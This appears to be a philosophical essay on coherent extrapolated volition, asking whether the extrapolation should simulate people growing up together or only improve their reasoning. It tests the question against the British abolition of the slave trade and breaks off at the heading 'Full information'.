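# Should extrapolated volition simulate shared social experience, or only better reasoning?

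## What coherent extrapolated volition asks for, clause by clause

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is a proposed goal for an artificial intelligence far more capable than people. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) argued that such a machine should work out what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together". It should then act where those wishes agree, rather than follow its programmers' own moral principles.

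Yudkowsky wrote the paper for the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its first title was "Collective Volition", and Yudkowsky (2004), in *Update to Friendly AI theory*, announced it as an account of what a "Friendly AI", his name for a safe superintelligence, should do. He left the engineering aside. He also meant CEV only as a starting point. The procedure estimates what people would want and may then replace itself with something they would prefer, such as a constitution or a different machine.

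Knowing more, thinking faster and being closer to one's own ideals all describe a person who reasons better, while growing up together involves other people. A designer could therefore extrapolate in two ways. Reasoning-only extrapolation gives each person more facts, arguments, thinking time and self-knowledge. Social extrapolation also models people meeting, living together and changing one another over the years. It is much harder to specify, because somebody has to decide who meets whom and in what sort of world. It is worth doing only if better reasoning alone would lead to a wrong result.

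### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this and hands him box A has done what Fred asked without helping him. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition.

He describes what went wrong in several ways. Fred would have been happier opening box B. He will predictably look back and wish he had chosen it. He wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along. If he had known one simple fact, he would have asked for B himself. These descriptions agree here because Fred and his better-informed self differ by only one fact. They could disagree in other cases, since a person can look back contentedly on a change in their life that no fact would have led them to choose.

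In the next, harder version of the story, Fred is a hunter-gatherer, and the question is what the code of a Friendly AI should look like. To answer it, Fred would have to learn whole disciplines that his people have never heard of, answer moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and perhaps become smarter. Even a crash course would take years, and Fred would change in different ways depending on how those years went, so different possible Freds would write different programs. Yudkowsky asks whether today's Fred would recognise any of them. Still, some of Fred's present wishes apply straightforwardly. He does not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he would not want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips.

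Yudkowsky calls the procedure that extrapolates from the actual Fred to the improved one "the dynamic". It takes in knowledge about Fred, possibly a complete readout of his brain, together with other facts such as where the diamond is. It then does "something complicated" and returns an estimate of Fred's volition. Calling a procedure an extrapolation doesn't guarantee that its output has anything to do with what Fred wants, since someone could swap Fred for a potted plant, decode the waving of its leaves and call the result his volition. Whether the
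output is Fred's volition depends on which changes the procedure makes to him, and Yudkowsky's four clauses describe those changes.

A few weeks later, Yudkowsky (2004) refined the proposal on a mailing list. In *Re: Collective Volition*, he wrote that the procedure should ask what extrapolated humankind would *decide*, and that asking what it would *want* is only a special case. His reason was that a person is a process that produces preferences, not a ranking of outcomes that a machine could copy. If that is right, a designer has to run that process forward for Fred and specify what he encounters along the way, because there is no list of his wishes in which to correct the factual errors.

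Yudkowsky describes the results with four quantities, the first three of which he calls ad hoc.

- Spread is how far an extrapolated wish is unpredictable, or varies between possible runs. If you have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on quantum randomness or on things nobody can compute, your volition about the banana is spread.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. Given the banana you would not want it, and refused the banana you would complain.
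- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to you as you are now. Fred accepts box B the moment he hears about the diamond, so the distance is short. At medium distance he would need long education and argument before the wish looked obvious in retrospect, and at long distance he would find it incomprehensible.
- Coherence is strong agreement between many people's extrapolated wishes, where the wishes are neither muddled nor spread and no strong disagreement counters them. It is no simple majority vote: a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled preference of 60%.

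Yudkowsky wants the machine's licence to act to shrink as spread and distance grow, and its licence to bring things about to shrink faster than its licence to prevent them. If the uncertainty grows too large, the machine should stop or call a programmer rather than guess. So anything a designer adds to the extrapolation, including years of simulated social experience, can reduce what the machine may do.

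### Why past moral change raises the question

Moral progress is one of Yudkowsky's main reasons for extrapolating volition. Under the heading "Encapsulate moral growth", he writes that humanity's moral ideas have improved greatly over the last few thousand years, and he expects them to improve further. Slavery once looked like "a normal and harmless institution". Some common practice today may be as bad, and the extrapolation has to run far enough to reveal the horror people would feel on realising it. His candidates, some of them jokes, include keeping chimpanzees in cages, sending children to school and buying mass-manufactured tools.

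Nick Bostrom (2014) gives the same reason, with historical examples, in *Superintelligence*, a book about machines smarter than people. Sixteenth-century Parisians burned cats for entertainment. Only a century and a half ago, law and moral custom fully supported slavery in the American South. Bostrom thinks that people today probably also hold at least one grave moral misconception, and that permanently writing today's convictions into a superintelligence would preserve that error.

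This suggests that we can judge a proposed procedure by imagining it applied to people of the past. We would give the slaveholders every relevant fact and as much time to think as they wanted, then see whether they turned against slavery. Perhaps they would, but some moral changes may have had causes other than reasoning. *Bounded Morality* (2026), which treats moral judgement as computation with limited resources, attributes longer-term moral progress to cultural, institutional or technological changes that alter what morality demands of people. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) goes further and describes moral systems as path-dependent, shaped by the supply of resources, population pressure, ecological risk and outside threats.

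Claims this general don't show what any particular change depended on. They are also compatible with a good deal of reasoning, since a new industry or a war may raise a question that people then think through well. But if the claims are even partly right, a procedure that adds only facts and thinking time could fail to reach the changes its designers hoped to find.

### Knowing more, thinking faster, being better

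Yudkowsky illustrates "knew more" with the diamond again. Fred believes it is in box A, and if he knew it was in box B, he would predictably ask for B. The clause changes Fred's beliefs, but not his tastes and loyalties except where they rest on those beliefs. Yudkowsky adds that Fred might refuse even to consider that he could be wrong about the boxes, refuse to discuss what should happen if he is, and still be indignant on finding box A empty. In that case his volition is muddled, and supplying the missing fact does not resolve the muddle.

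The example doesn't settle what counts as knowledge. Someone can learn where a diamond is from a single sentence, but may not be able to learn that way what it is like to be someone's property, or to work for years beside a person they had considered inferior. Under this heading, Yudkowsky doesn't discuss whether the procedure should supply knowledge of that kind.

"Thought faster" covers both more time to think and greater ability. For example, someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but with an extra week of thought they would see, and prefer, a neat solution that needs three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky extends the phrase to thinking smarter, by which he means running a person's existing mental processes with more computing power or more neurons. Distance rises as the results get harder for the present self to follow. This clause alone adds no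 outside information, so a person who thought for a thousand years would still be working from the evidence and memories they began with.

Even these two clauses assume some standard of good thinking. *Position* (2026), which argues that AI should serve human aspirations and not human flaws, notes that "if we knew more, thought faster" already presupposes accuracy and competence, and adds that both can be checked against the outside world today. This is an advantage of reasoning-only extrapolation, because anyone can test Fred's belief about the box by opening it, while a designer has no comparable test for whether Fred grew up with the right people.

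The clause "were more the people we wished we were" deals with motives. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to murder Steve and says his reason is that Steve hurts other people. Suppose the procedure can look inside Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve and that his stated reason is a rationalisation. Fred also believes hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill, and he hopes one day to become a "celestial being of pure energy" who hates nobody. A projection of his development shows this hope deepening, even after he learns that celestial beings are a myth. If his hatred were reduced, Fred would be horrified by his earlier self. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include the murder, and he counts this as a medium-distance result.

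Fred's own wishes set the direction of change here. Yudkowsky distinguishes "human", meaning what people are, from "humane", meaning what people, being human, wish they were, and he wants the procedure to follow the wish. This can increase spread, because someone unsure what kind of person to become is also unsure about thousands of later decisions. It can also reduce spread, because someone torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were nicer.

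Other people appear in this clause only as objects of Fred's feelings, and Steve never gets to respond. The clause also does little for people who don't wish to be better. Yudkowsky asks what happens if only 20% of humanity cares about niceness. He thinks it unlikely that most people lack any wish to be better, but he calls his own reasoning about this worthless. He admits that if most people do lack it, a majority might vote for rules that the kinder minority would find abhorrent.

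The murder case also involves more than self-improvement. Fred's hope deepens "over years", and if he spends those years among people who praise revenge, it may fade instead. Yudkowsky can reasonably stipulate in an example that the hope grows, but a designer predicting whether a real Fred's hope will grow would need to know something about his neighbours.

### Growing up farther together

Yudkowsky explains the last of the four clauses, "had grown up farther together", mostly by what it rules out. A model of humanity's extrapolated volition should not describe the person you would become if you made your decisions "alone in a padded cell". People predictably interact, so the procedure "must take a shot at extrapolating human interactions".

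He gives two reasons, which lead to different designs. The first is that an extrapolation that includes interaction is closer to reality. The second is that it can take in "memetic and social forces contributing to niceness", where "memetic" refers to ideas as they spread from one person to the next. A designer aiming for accuracy would include whatever people really do to each other, so a forecast of fifty years of living together would contain advertising and bullying as well as friendship. To promote niceness, the designer would have to choose among these influences, which requires some prior idea of which ones make people nicer.

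Yudkowsky favors letting the extrapolated volition choose which social influences to include. He writes that it "may judge some memetic dynamics as not worth extrapolating"; for example, it need not search out the most appealing trash-talk television show. That case is easy because most people would be happy for their future selves to be spared the worst of television. The choice is harder for influences people disagree about, such as religious revivals, political parties and schools, which one group sees as a force for niceness and another sees as manipulation.

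Later in the paper, while discussing people who may not wish to be better, Yudkowsky says that social forces are covered by this clause "if we want them to be". This sounds weaker than "must", but another part of his definition may reconcile the two. He wants the volition "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", which he explains as an earlier step in the calculation. Before working out what kind of AI Fred's volition wants, the procedure checks whether Fred wants a given desire of his included at all. If the same check applies to social influences, interaction is included by default, and people's wishes can exclude parts of it.

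The result depends on which version of the person decides which social influences to exclude. A slaveholder as he is today may well exclude the people whose company would have changed him. If the decision falls to the man he becomes after years in their company, they have already influenced him before anyone approved it. Yudkowsky addresses a similar circularity when a correspondent proposes giving the wise more weight. He answers that you cannot ask what definition of wisdom you would choose if you were already wiser by that definition, but you can ask what definition you would choose if you knew more and thought faster, then let that improved self define the next step, keeping track of the growing distance. A designer could apply this method to social influences by letting better-informed selves choose the company for the next round. Yudkowsky doesn't propose this in the 2004 paper, and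 its drawback is that selves improved only in knowledge and reasoning could veto social experience at the first step.

Other passages show that Yudkowsky meant the clause seriously. A reader asked him how to extrapolate what people would think if they knew more or thought faster. He replied that he had in mind a detailed model of each mind, and that the procedure approximates an ideal in which someone "inserted new knowledge, had you sit down and think for a year", and then watched what your opinion would be "after growing up for fifty years". Growing up is therefore a separate operation from thinking, and a much longer one. He doesn't mention who else is around during the fifty years, but given the padded cell passage, he can hardly mean fifty years of solitude.

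He is just as direct when asked how detailed the extrapolation must be. He pictures an attempt to extrapolate "individual minds and their social interaction", and explains that he describes it this way in order to define what he wants to approximate. The machine might reach the answer by much cruder means, since it needs only the volition of a whole population and only the parts of it that are predictable. But a crude estimate is still an estimate of something, and what it estimates includes people affecting one another. (Whether a very detailed model of a person would itself be a person is a worry he answers separately.)

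Yudkowsky also imagines programmers whose morality he detests advising him on how not to ruin the future. He thinks they would tell him to distrust his present self and extrapolate an Eliezer who, among other improvements, had grown up farther "together with humanity". That Eliezer "might be able to leap out of his fundamental errors". So living with others, along with the other three changes, is supposed to help correct mistakes, including moral ones.

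The paper gives the clause less support on two points. Yudkowsky says that social interaction is probably intractable to predict in the real world, but no more so than individual volition. He offers no argument for this comparison, and there is room to doubt it, since modeling a conversation requires modeling each speaker and how they affect each other. He also leaves growing up together out of his list of reasons why people's extrapolated wishes might come to agree, which are knowledge, faster thinking, the wish to be better, and the exclusion of decisions that people would not want counted. Growing up together might bring people closer or divide them into hostile camps, and anyone who includes it because they expect it to produce agreement cannot cite the 2004 paper as support.

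### Three readings of "together"

A designer still has to know what the simulated people are supposed to do together. "Together" could mean exchanging arguments, maturing through relationships, or living through the same material conditions.

If "had grown up farther together" meant only exchanging arguments, the clause would be nearly redundant. Other people would be useful because they raise considerations that one would have missed, but a solitary thinker with enough time and intelligence could in principle find the same arguments, and "thought faster" already supplies both. Yudkowsky gives this reading some support, since he describes CEV as extrapolating, among other things, argument about morality and "the memes we argue together". But on this reading a padded cell would only be a slow place to think, which "thought faster" would fix. His objection to the cell makes better sense if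 he believed that something happens between people which thinking alone does not reproduce.

Maturing through relationships is the reading that best fits the text. People grow up by depending on others, looking after children, quarrelling and making peace, and they often come to care about different things without having lost an argument. This fits the words "grown up", the mention of social forces alongside memetic ones, and the fifty years. But Yudkowsky does not say which relationships, or with whom, so a slaveholder who matures for half a century among other slaveholders would also count as having grown up together with people.

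Shared material conditions, such as going hungry in the same bad harvest, working in the same factory or living under the same new law, may change people's views. Yudkowsky nowhere says what work the extrapolated people do, how rich they are or what institutions they live under. He does say that CEV extrapolates "everything that changes our choices", which is broad enough to cover these conditions. His list of possible future horrors also hints that they matter. It includes living without access to sandestins, magical servants in Jack Vance's fantasy novels, and that could seem a crime only to people who had sandestins. A joke is thin evidence, but this one works because moral horror can depend on what a society can provide.

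The 2004 text supports the exchange of arguments and, more strongly, maturing through relationships. It does not specify material conditions, but a model of people growing up over fifty years has to include some, so its designers must choose whether those people experience hunger and hard work.

Bostrom reads the clause similarly but more cautiously. He writes that it "seems to mean" that people would have done their learning, cognitive enhancement and self-improvement "under conditions of suitable social interaction with one another". On this reading, all the other improvements take place in company, so a designer could not run the reasoning first and add the company afterwards. "Suitable" serves the same purpose as Yudkowsky's remark about television, and Bostrom gives no standard for it either. He also warns that CEV is "the merest schematic", with free parameters that different designers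 could fill in differently.

### The later wording without it

Yudkowsky returned to the proposal on Arbital, a website for explanations of mathematics and AI alignment. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* begins with three counterfactual conditions and later lists three "core directions" in Yudkowsky's version of extrapolation: knowledge, arguments and reflectivity, which means self-knowledge with some added self-control. These correspond to the 2004 clauses as follows.

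| Clause of 2004 | Condition on Arbital | Core direction on Arbital |
|---|---|---|
| Knew more | People know everything the AI knows | Increased knowledge |
| Thought faster | People think as fast as the AI and consider all the arguments | Increased consideration of arguments |
| Were more the people we wished we were | People know themselves perfectly and have better self-control or power to change themselves | Increased reflectivity |
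| Had grown up farther together | None | None |

The match is loose in places. For instance, a wish to be a kinder person is more than self-knowledge. But nothing on the Arbital side corresponds to growing up with others, and the page's examples of valid moral change follow the same pattern of facts, arguments and self-understanding. One example does involve a second person, but only to deliver an argument. In it, someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations.

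The page gives no reason for the omission. It introduces the three directions as extrapolation "considered on an individual level", and a list with that heading would naturally leave out a social item. This explains only part of the omission, because the three conditions at the top of the page concern what existing humans in general would want, and they contain no social item either. Yudkowsky may have changed his mind, taken the clause for granted, or left it out for brevity, so a designer should not cite the page as a retraction.

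Both wordings remain in use. The wiki entry on CEV at LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, keeps all four clauses from 2004. LessWrong's companion page on extrapolated volition as a moral theory covers only what a person would conclude with more knowledge, more arguments, better self-understanding and more self-control. Recent summaries tend to mention only better reasoning. *Positive Alignment* (2026) lists intelligence, wisdom, knowledge, reflection, less confusion and more time to deliberate. *Position* is slightly better, with "more rational, knowledgeable, and united", but unity is a result that people can reach by silencing each other as well as by growing up together.

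Someone who specifies the procedure from Arbital or these summaries will therefore build reasoning-only extrapolation, unlike someone who works from the 2004 paper. How much this difference matters depends on whether living together has ever changed people's moral views in a way that facts, arguments and self-knowledge could not have, which is partly a historical question.

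## Finding what a past moral change depended on: the British abolition of the slave trade

A designer can study that historical question one change at a time, listing what moved people and asking whether a reasoning-only extrapolation would have supplied each cause. The British campaign against the slave trade is a good first case because it has a fairly clear beginning and end, and hardly anyone today defends the trade. Thomas Clarkson, Granville Sharp and others founded the Society for Effecting the Abolition of the Slave Trade in 1787. William Wilberforce took up the cause in Parliament, which outlawed the trade in 1807. Slavery itself lasted longer, and the Sentience Institute, which studies social movements, dates its abolition by the British government to 1833.

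Suppose someone had run CEV in 1780. Would a reasoning-only version have come out against the trade?

The campaigners did much more than argue. The philosopher Agnes Tam, in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, describes their public meetings, pamphlets, poems, petitions to Parliament and boycott of sugar and rum. The campaigners also circulated a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes* with 454 people packed into its hold, which Clarkson said made "an instantaneous impression of horror". Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano, both formerly enslaved, wrote books and helped form a group called the Sons of Africa. Enslaved people rebelled in the colonies and on the ships, and their resistance turned some former seamen and slaveholders into activists.

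None of this explains why the campaign began when it did. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown gives much of the credit to the American Revolution. He thinks the war made the movement possible, because Britons and Americans began to use the issue of slavery against each other in a political quarrel, but he doesn't think it caused the movement.

### Changing a wish and enacting it

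CEV would not need a petition to show Parliament what the public already thinks, because the machine would read people's wishes directly and act on them itself. So before asking whether an extrapolation must simulate some cause of abolition, a designer should ask whether that cause changed anyone's wishes or only turned existing ones into law.

Brown's work suggests that much of the campaign was of the second kind. He found many people who learned about the slave trade, were horrified, and did nothing. He considers this normal and compares it to his own meat-eating, which he continues even though he thinks it is ethically indefensible. He thinks historians have been too quick to assume that once people hold the right values, their actions need no further explanation.

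It can be hard to tell which kind of change a particular person went through. John Newton captained slave ships and later campaigned against the trade. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson cites him as someone who had no scruples for decades, until abolitionists confronted him. Tam replies that Newton may have changed his mind before the movement began (historians dispute this) and broke his silence only in 1788, with a pamphlet about what he had seen. Anderson's account implies that the movement changed what Newton wanted, whereas Tam's implies that it made it easier for him to voice a view he already held.

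Some causes fall in between. Someone may think the trade wicked and still care more about cheap sugar or the greatness of Britain. A cause that makes him care more about the wickedness gives him no new belief, but it changes what he wants on balance. This matters because the strength of a wish counts in CEV. If a nation's people mildly disapprove of the slave trade but would hate to lose the income, they give the machine little to act on.

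The table sorts the main causes in this way. "Weight" means how much an existing belief counts against the other things a person wants.

| Cause | What it did | What it changed | Would reasoning-only extrapolation supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about the trade | Made people look at a cruelty they had avoided thinking about | Belief and weight | The facts, yes; the shock of seeing them, perhaps |
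| Moral and religious arguments | Discredited old excuses for slavery | Belief | Yes, though people may reason from the same premises to opposite conclusions |
| Testimony of formerly enslaved people | Refuted claims that Africans were naturally slavish | Belief, perhaps weight | What the witnesses said, yes; the effect of meeting them, unclear |
| National honour after the American war | Made opposing slavery a sign of British virtue | Weight | Doubtful |
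| Organization and petitions | Showed Parliament, and other Britons, how many people objected | Mostly enactment | No, but it is mostly unnecessary |
| Economic interest | Worked mainly against abolition | Weight | Self-knowledge might expose its influence without removing it |
| Resistance by the enslaved | Showed that they were determined to be free, and made slavery harder to run | Belief, weight and enactment | The information, yes; the pressure, no |

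The last column contains judgements, and someone who knows the period better might change several of them. Most of the disagreement is about national honour and resistance, and how much either matters depends on what Britons believed before the campaign started.

### Did Britons already think slavery was wrong?

Tam argues that the British public knew slavery was evil long before the abolition movement but was apathetic about it. As evidence, she points out that the trade's British defenders, unlike American slaveholders, mostly avoided questions of justice and talked about the national economy. If she is right, a reasoning-only extrapolation would be easy, since it wouldn't have to change anyone's moral beliefs.

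But some of her own evidence points the other way. She writes that before the campaign the public took the trade for granted as a "necessary evil", and people who call something a necessary evil dislike it but still think it should continue, all things considered. She also quotes Robert Bisset, a Scottish writer of the time, who says that even in a period of great zeal for English liberty "no opponent of arbitrary power ever questioned the justice of Negro slavery". Bisset was exaggerating if he meant literally nobody, but he doesn't seem to be describing a public that privately knew slavery was unjust.

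Brown's version fits the evidence better. He thinks people could see that slavery was wrong but also saw it as the way the world worked. In the 1770s American patriots blamed British slave merchants for slavery, and the British blamed American planters. Brown says in an interview with the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours that neither side meant to abolish slavery. But you can only blame people for something they could have done differently, so through the quarrel people came to see slavery as a choice, and opposing it now reflected well on a person.

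People could easily learn from a reasoning-only extrapolation that slavery was a choice, because this is true. The extrapolation could also supply many of the arguments. Brown now gives new ideas more weight than he did in his book *Moral Capital*. An old justification for slavery was that slaves were prisoners of a just war whose captors had spared their lives, and in the mid-eighteenth century people came to see this as a ridiculous fiction. Brown also now thinks that Montesquieu's *The Spirit of the Laws* was crucial to much antislavery thought outside Quaker circles.

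Brown's evidence on natural rights is more awkward for the reasoning-only view. European thinkers had the idea for centuries without extending it to enslaved Africans. They began to when American colonists invoked natural rights against Parliament, and the Quaker pamphleteer Anthony Benezet asked about the natural rights of the people the colonists owned. Brown concludes that the idea would not have led to abolition by itself. He may be right about the history, but I don't think it tells us much about CEV, because nobody spent those centuries following up the argument. An extrapolated person who considers every argument will eventually consider Benezet's.

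How they interpret it is less certain. The historian Alec Ryrie writes in *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong* (2015) that as Protestant activists attacked slavery more forcefully in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, other Protestants "defended it ever more idealistically". Although both sides had largely the same scriptures, their views moved further apart the more they argued.

### Whether honour needs other people

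Tam explains the apathy by saying that Britons were following a social norm. She borrows the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's account, in which a norm is a joint commitment and members of a group owe it to each other to conform. Before the 1770s, Tam says, the British idea of national honour included commerce, prosperity and the sanctity of private property, so supporting the slave trade was part of being a good Briton. Telling people that the trade was cruel did little good, since they already knew. Abolitionists succeeded by arguing that national honour required abolition. Sharp called slavery "a national sin", and pamphleteers addressed their readers as Britons. The pro-slavery side said British freedom meant freedom to trade, while abolitionists said it meant freedom from arbitrary power.

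In one respect this favours a reasoning-only procedure. If people go along with a norm because everyone expects it of everyone else, a machine with access to all their private wishes doesn't have this problem. Tam gives an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Many restaurant and hotel owners in the segregated American South would have made more money by serving everyone, but turned black customers away because other whites expected it. Some of them later lobbied for the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned the practice. They already wanted to stop, provided that their neighbours did too, and an extrapolation could reveal this without simulating a civil rights movement.

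But Tam also believes that belonging to a group gives people genuine reasons that morality doesn't always override. She asks whether being a righteous man is always more important than being a patriot or a loving parent. Suppose a Briton of 1780 thinks about this for a thousand years and decides that national greatness comes first. On Tam's account, people like him changed their minds because other Britons persuaded the country to mean something different by "British". He can't settle that meaning by himself, however long he reasons, because what a nation is proud of depends on what enough of its members accept.

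I think this is the best argument for social extrapolation from the British case. It holds even without the gap between belief and action, since the man in the example has no unfulfilled wish to end the trade. But it requires Tam to be right that the new idea of honour changed what people wanted. The idea may only have given them a convenient way to express what they already wanted.

### Self-interest and false beliefs

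A more cynical view is that thinking and honour both had little to do with abolition. In *Value evolution*, a LessWrong post about CEV, Phil Goetz claims that people adopted every moral advance when it became economically advantageous to those in power. He concludes that reflection doesn't change our values. He also thinks that nobody can find out how a culture will develop without simulating it.

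His example is American slavery. He says that the northern states had little use for slaves because of their short growing season, and that farm machinery was about to make slavery unprofitable in the South. Commenters objected that cotton picking was not widely automated until the mid-twentieth century, and that most tropical colonies in the New World abolished slavery before the United States did.

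Britain fits Goetz's theory even less well. Brown says the movement arose when the slave trade was at its height, and Tam says that national economic interest was not why Parliament passed the Act. A weaker version of Goetz's claim survives. Brown told 80,000 Hours that ideals weren't enough, and that the change had to "feel useful and beneficial to really important people". But something can be useful in a political argument without being profitable, and that usefulness may have affected when people acted more than what they wanted.

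Another commenter objected, more basically, that CEV starts from the values people have and changes them only in ways they would want, so it isn't a forecast of what they will value in the future. This seems correct to me, and it means Goetz's argument supports the opposite conclusion. If values do drift towards whatever benefits the powerful, a designer has good reason to keep that drift out of the extrapolation.

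In a different reply to Goetz, one commenter argued that American slavery depended on false beliefs. Its defenders filled whole books with untrue claims about black people, which they would hardly have done if slavery could have survived without them. The commenter concluded that slavery would have ended quickly if everyone had consciously rejected those claims, so a procedure that only corrects beliefs can "extrapolate" it out of existence. Someone else answered that slavery required no false beliefs, only that white people not care much about black people. The first commenter replied that people tend to care more about someone when they know personal details about them, so accurate knowledge should also increase caring.

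If Tam is right that the trade's defenders avoided moral arguments and talked about money, there were fewer false moral claims to correct in Britain. That leaves the belief that the trade was necessary. A fully informed Briton might have learned that the country could prosper without it. But the trade was flourishing, so he might also have learned that abolition would be expensive, and his support would then depend on how much he cared about the enslaved people.

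An argument against slavery troubled at least one slaveholder, although he was American. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, describes William Henry Brisbane, a Baptist minister in South Carolina who edited a proslavery paper. In 1835 he read a chapter of a philosophy textbook which argued that slavery violated the slaves' right to personal liberty. It shook him because he couldn't refute it without giving up his own republican principles, but he didn't yet stop defending slavery. A defender of reasoning-only extrapolation would say that Brisbane needed more time and more honesty with himself, and that the procedure provides both.

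### Power and resistance

Anderson doubts that more thinking would be enough for people in Brisbane's position. As Tam presents her view, people who hold unaccountable power over others find it very hard to tell what is right from what they want, and they distort the facts or the principles without noticing. Her example is Nicolas de Condorcet, a French philosopher who sincerely opposed slavery and believed in universal human rights. He imagined that people freed immediately would form mobs, take revenge and wreck the colonies, so he wanted gradual emancipation, and he imagined that the former masters could teach the people they had abused how to use their freedom. Condorcet was already intelligent, and more intelligence might only have helped him find better excuses.

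Elizabeth Anderson's remedy is contention, meaning protest, disobedience and rebellion by the people on the losing side, who press their claims until the powerful have to answer them. Contention also supplies ideas that the powerful lack. White abolitionists tended to think that slavery was wrong because it was cruel, and that they owed the slaves sympathy and protection. Black abolitionists corrected them and demanded full political and legal rights. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), Anderson gives two ways to discover better norms, reducing bias and conducting "experiments in living". In her 2014 lecture, she says that such experiments are more likely to correct moral bias when everyone affected can take part.

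A designer who favours reasoning alone can fairly reply that the procedure could examine Condorcet's mind, as it did with Fred's hatred of Steve, and show him that his fears are unfounded and convenient. It could also present the black abolitionists' demands to him directly. But he might not take those demands seriously while he still held power. Anderson thinks the powerful don't really listen until they can no longer routinely get their way, and an extra thousand years of thought wouldn't reduce their power.

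It's unclear how much the British campaign supports Anderson. Tam objects that most of the participants were white Britons, and that the enslaved did not take part equally or directly. Brown adds that none of the abolitionists really asked enslaved people what they wanted. Parliament therefore ended the trade without the kind of equal contest that Anderson recommends. Still, Tam accepts that resistance mattered indirectly. In the case Sharp brought on behalf of a fugitive slave, Lord Mansfield ruled against the owner, and the public took this to mean that slavery was foreign to English law. Tam thinks Mansfield would not have ruled this way if years of resistance had not taught white people to see the enslaved as persons.

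The Quakers, who had no fixed theology and let any member speak, offer the closest thing to a controlled comparison. In Pennsylvania and the other northern colonies, slaves were usually 5 or 10% of the population and did the same work as poorer whites. Quakers there went from occasional protests to expelling members who owned slaves. Barbados also had many Quakers in the late seventeenth century, but it was a sugar colony that depended on slavery. Others quickly silenced the few Quakers who objected, and according to Brown, the Barbados Quakers never became significant abolitionists.

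The Barbados Quakers can't have lacked facts about slavery, since they lived among far more of it than the Philadelphia Quakers did. Their material situation therefore seems to have made the difference, which would support simulating people's conditions as well as their arguments. But the objectors in Barbados may have lost only the chance to speak, in which case their neighbours' wishes could have been much the same as those in Philadelphia. Brown warns that no single variable explains the difference.

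Experience also doesn't reliably produce the right answer. Brown describes West African princes who traded slaves until other traders seized them and shipped them to the Americas. They later reached England, returned home, and went straight back to trading slaves. They knew firsthand what it was like to be enslaved, but they seem to have concluded only that it was terrible when it happened to people like them.

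### How good is the evidence?

These are all explanations of what caused people to change. Rehren and Blunden (2024) argue in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* that nobody has the evidence to say whether moral reasoning was a cause. They focus on reasoning as a direct cause, where enough people reason their way to a better view to change the whole society. Reasoning could also be an indirect cause, where a few people reason their way to a better view and the rest follow because of prestige, law or pressure to conform.

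To show that pamphlets full of facts changed British minds, a historian would have to show that the people who learned the facts were the same people who turned against the trade, not just that both groups grew. The historian would also have to show that the learning came first, since people who already dislike the trade are more likely to pick up a pamphlet about it. Shared causes would have to be ruled out too, such as rising prosperity, which might make people both better informed and more generous. None of this is possible for the 1780s, because we have no surveys or repeated observations of the same people. Rehren and Blunden criticize Tam, among others, for assuming that abolitionists persuaded people by giving them reasons, when emotion or conformity might explain the same result.

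Psychology experiments don't fill the gap. In one study, people rated dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, and changing the order of the dilemmas moved one rating by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Some philosophers have taken this as a sign that people were making their judgements consistent. Even if it is, a half-point shift is a much smaller change than deciding that slavery is wrong. Research suggests that contact between groups reduces prejudice mainly by lowering anxiety and increasing empathy, with knowledge playing a smaller part.

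Rehren and Blunden conclude that we have no idea whether reasoning has an effect, and explanations based on honour or resistance have just as much trouble meeting their standards. Their evidence also concerns ordinary people thinking for ordinary lengths of time, so it doesn't show what someone would conclude with every relevant fact and centuries to consider them. But it does raise a problem for reasoning-only extrapolation. If most Britons turned against the trade because their neighbours did, they never had to be persuaded by the arguments. The procedure would have to persuade them by argument alone, and there is no historical record of anyone trying to do that.

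### Using the case to judge a procedure

A designer can safely leave out the committees and petitions, except where they changed how much people cared. Facts and arguments are easy to add, and they play some role in every account except Goetz's. This case doesn't show whether a well-informed Briton, thinking alone, would have put the lives of Africans above national greatness. A procedure that leaves out social experience depends on a guess that he would.

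The guess may matter less than it seems, because CEV extrapolates all of humanity, not just the British, and so would have included enslaved people from the start. Brown is sure that they would have called slavery a violation of their rights if polled, whatever words they used for those rights. Under Yudkowsky's test for coherence, an objection that strong and clear might have stopped the machine from supporting the trade even if no slaveholder had changed his mind. Counting the victims would then have achieved much of what people hope moral growth will achieve. It would not help victims who aren't counted, who may include the caged chimpanzees in Yudkowsky's example.

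Reproducing the outcome of 1807 should also not be enough for a procedure to pass. According to the Acton Institute, Wilberforce wrote that year that slavery itself should continue for a while because he thought the slaves were not yet ready for freedom. Brown says that none of the abolitionists thought freed people should be fully equal, and that nearly all expected them to go on working much as before. Many also expected slavery to decline steadily once the trade stopped, which did not happen. An extrapolation run on the Britain of 1780 that returned only "end the trade" would match the historical record but fall well short of what most people now believe.

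## Deciding whether information can replace experience

A designer could avoid that guess by reading "knew more" generously, so that it covers what experiences are like as well as facts. The procedure could then teach the Briton of 1780 everything that other people's company would have taught him, without modelling the company. The argument runs as follows:

1. When living with others improves a person's moral views, it does so by teaching them something.
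2. Part of what it teaches is what certain experiences are like.
3. "Knew more" adds everything relevant that a person doesn't yet know, including what experiences are like.
4. A procedure can add that kind of knowledge without modelling a life among other people.
5. Therefore "had grown up farther together" adds nothing to "knew more".

Spending time with others also changes people without teaching them anything, for instance by wearing them down, but most designers would gladly leave out such changes. The premise most open to doubt is that a procedure can add the knowledge gained from shared experience without simulating the experience itself. Philosophers debated a very similar premise a decade before CEV because a well-known theory of what is good for a person depends on it.

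### Full information

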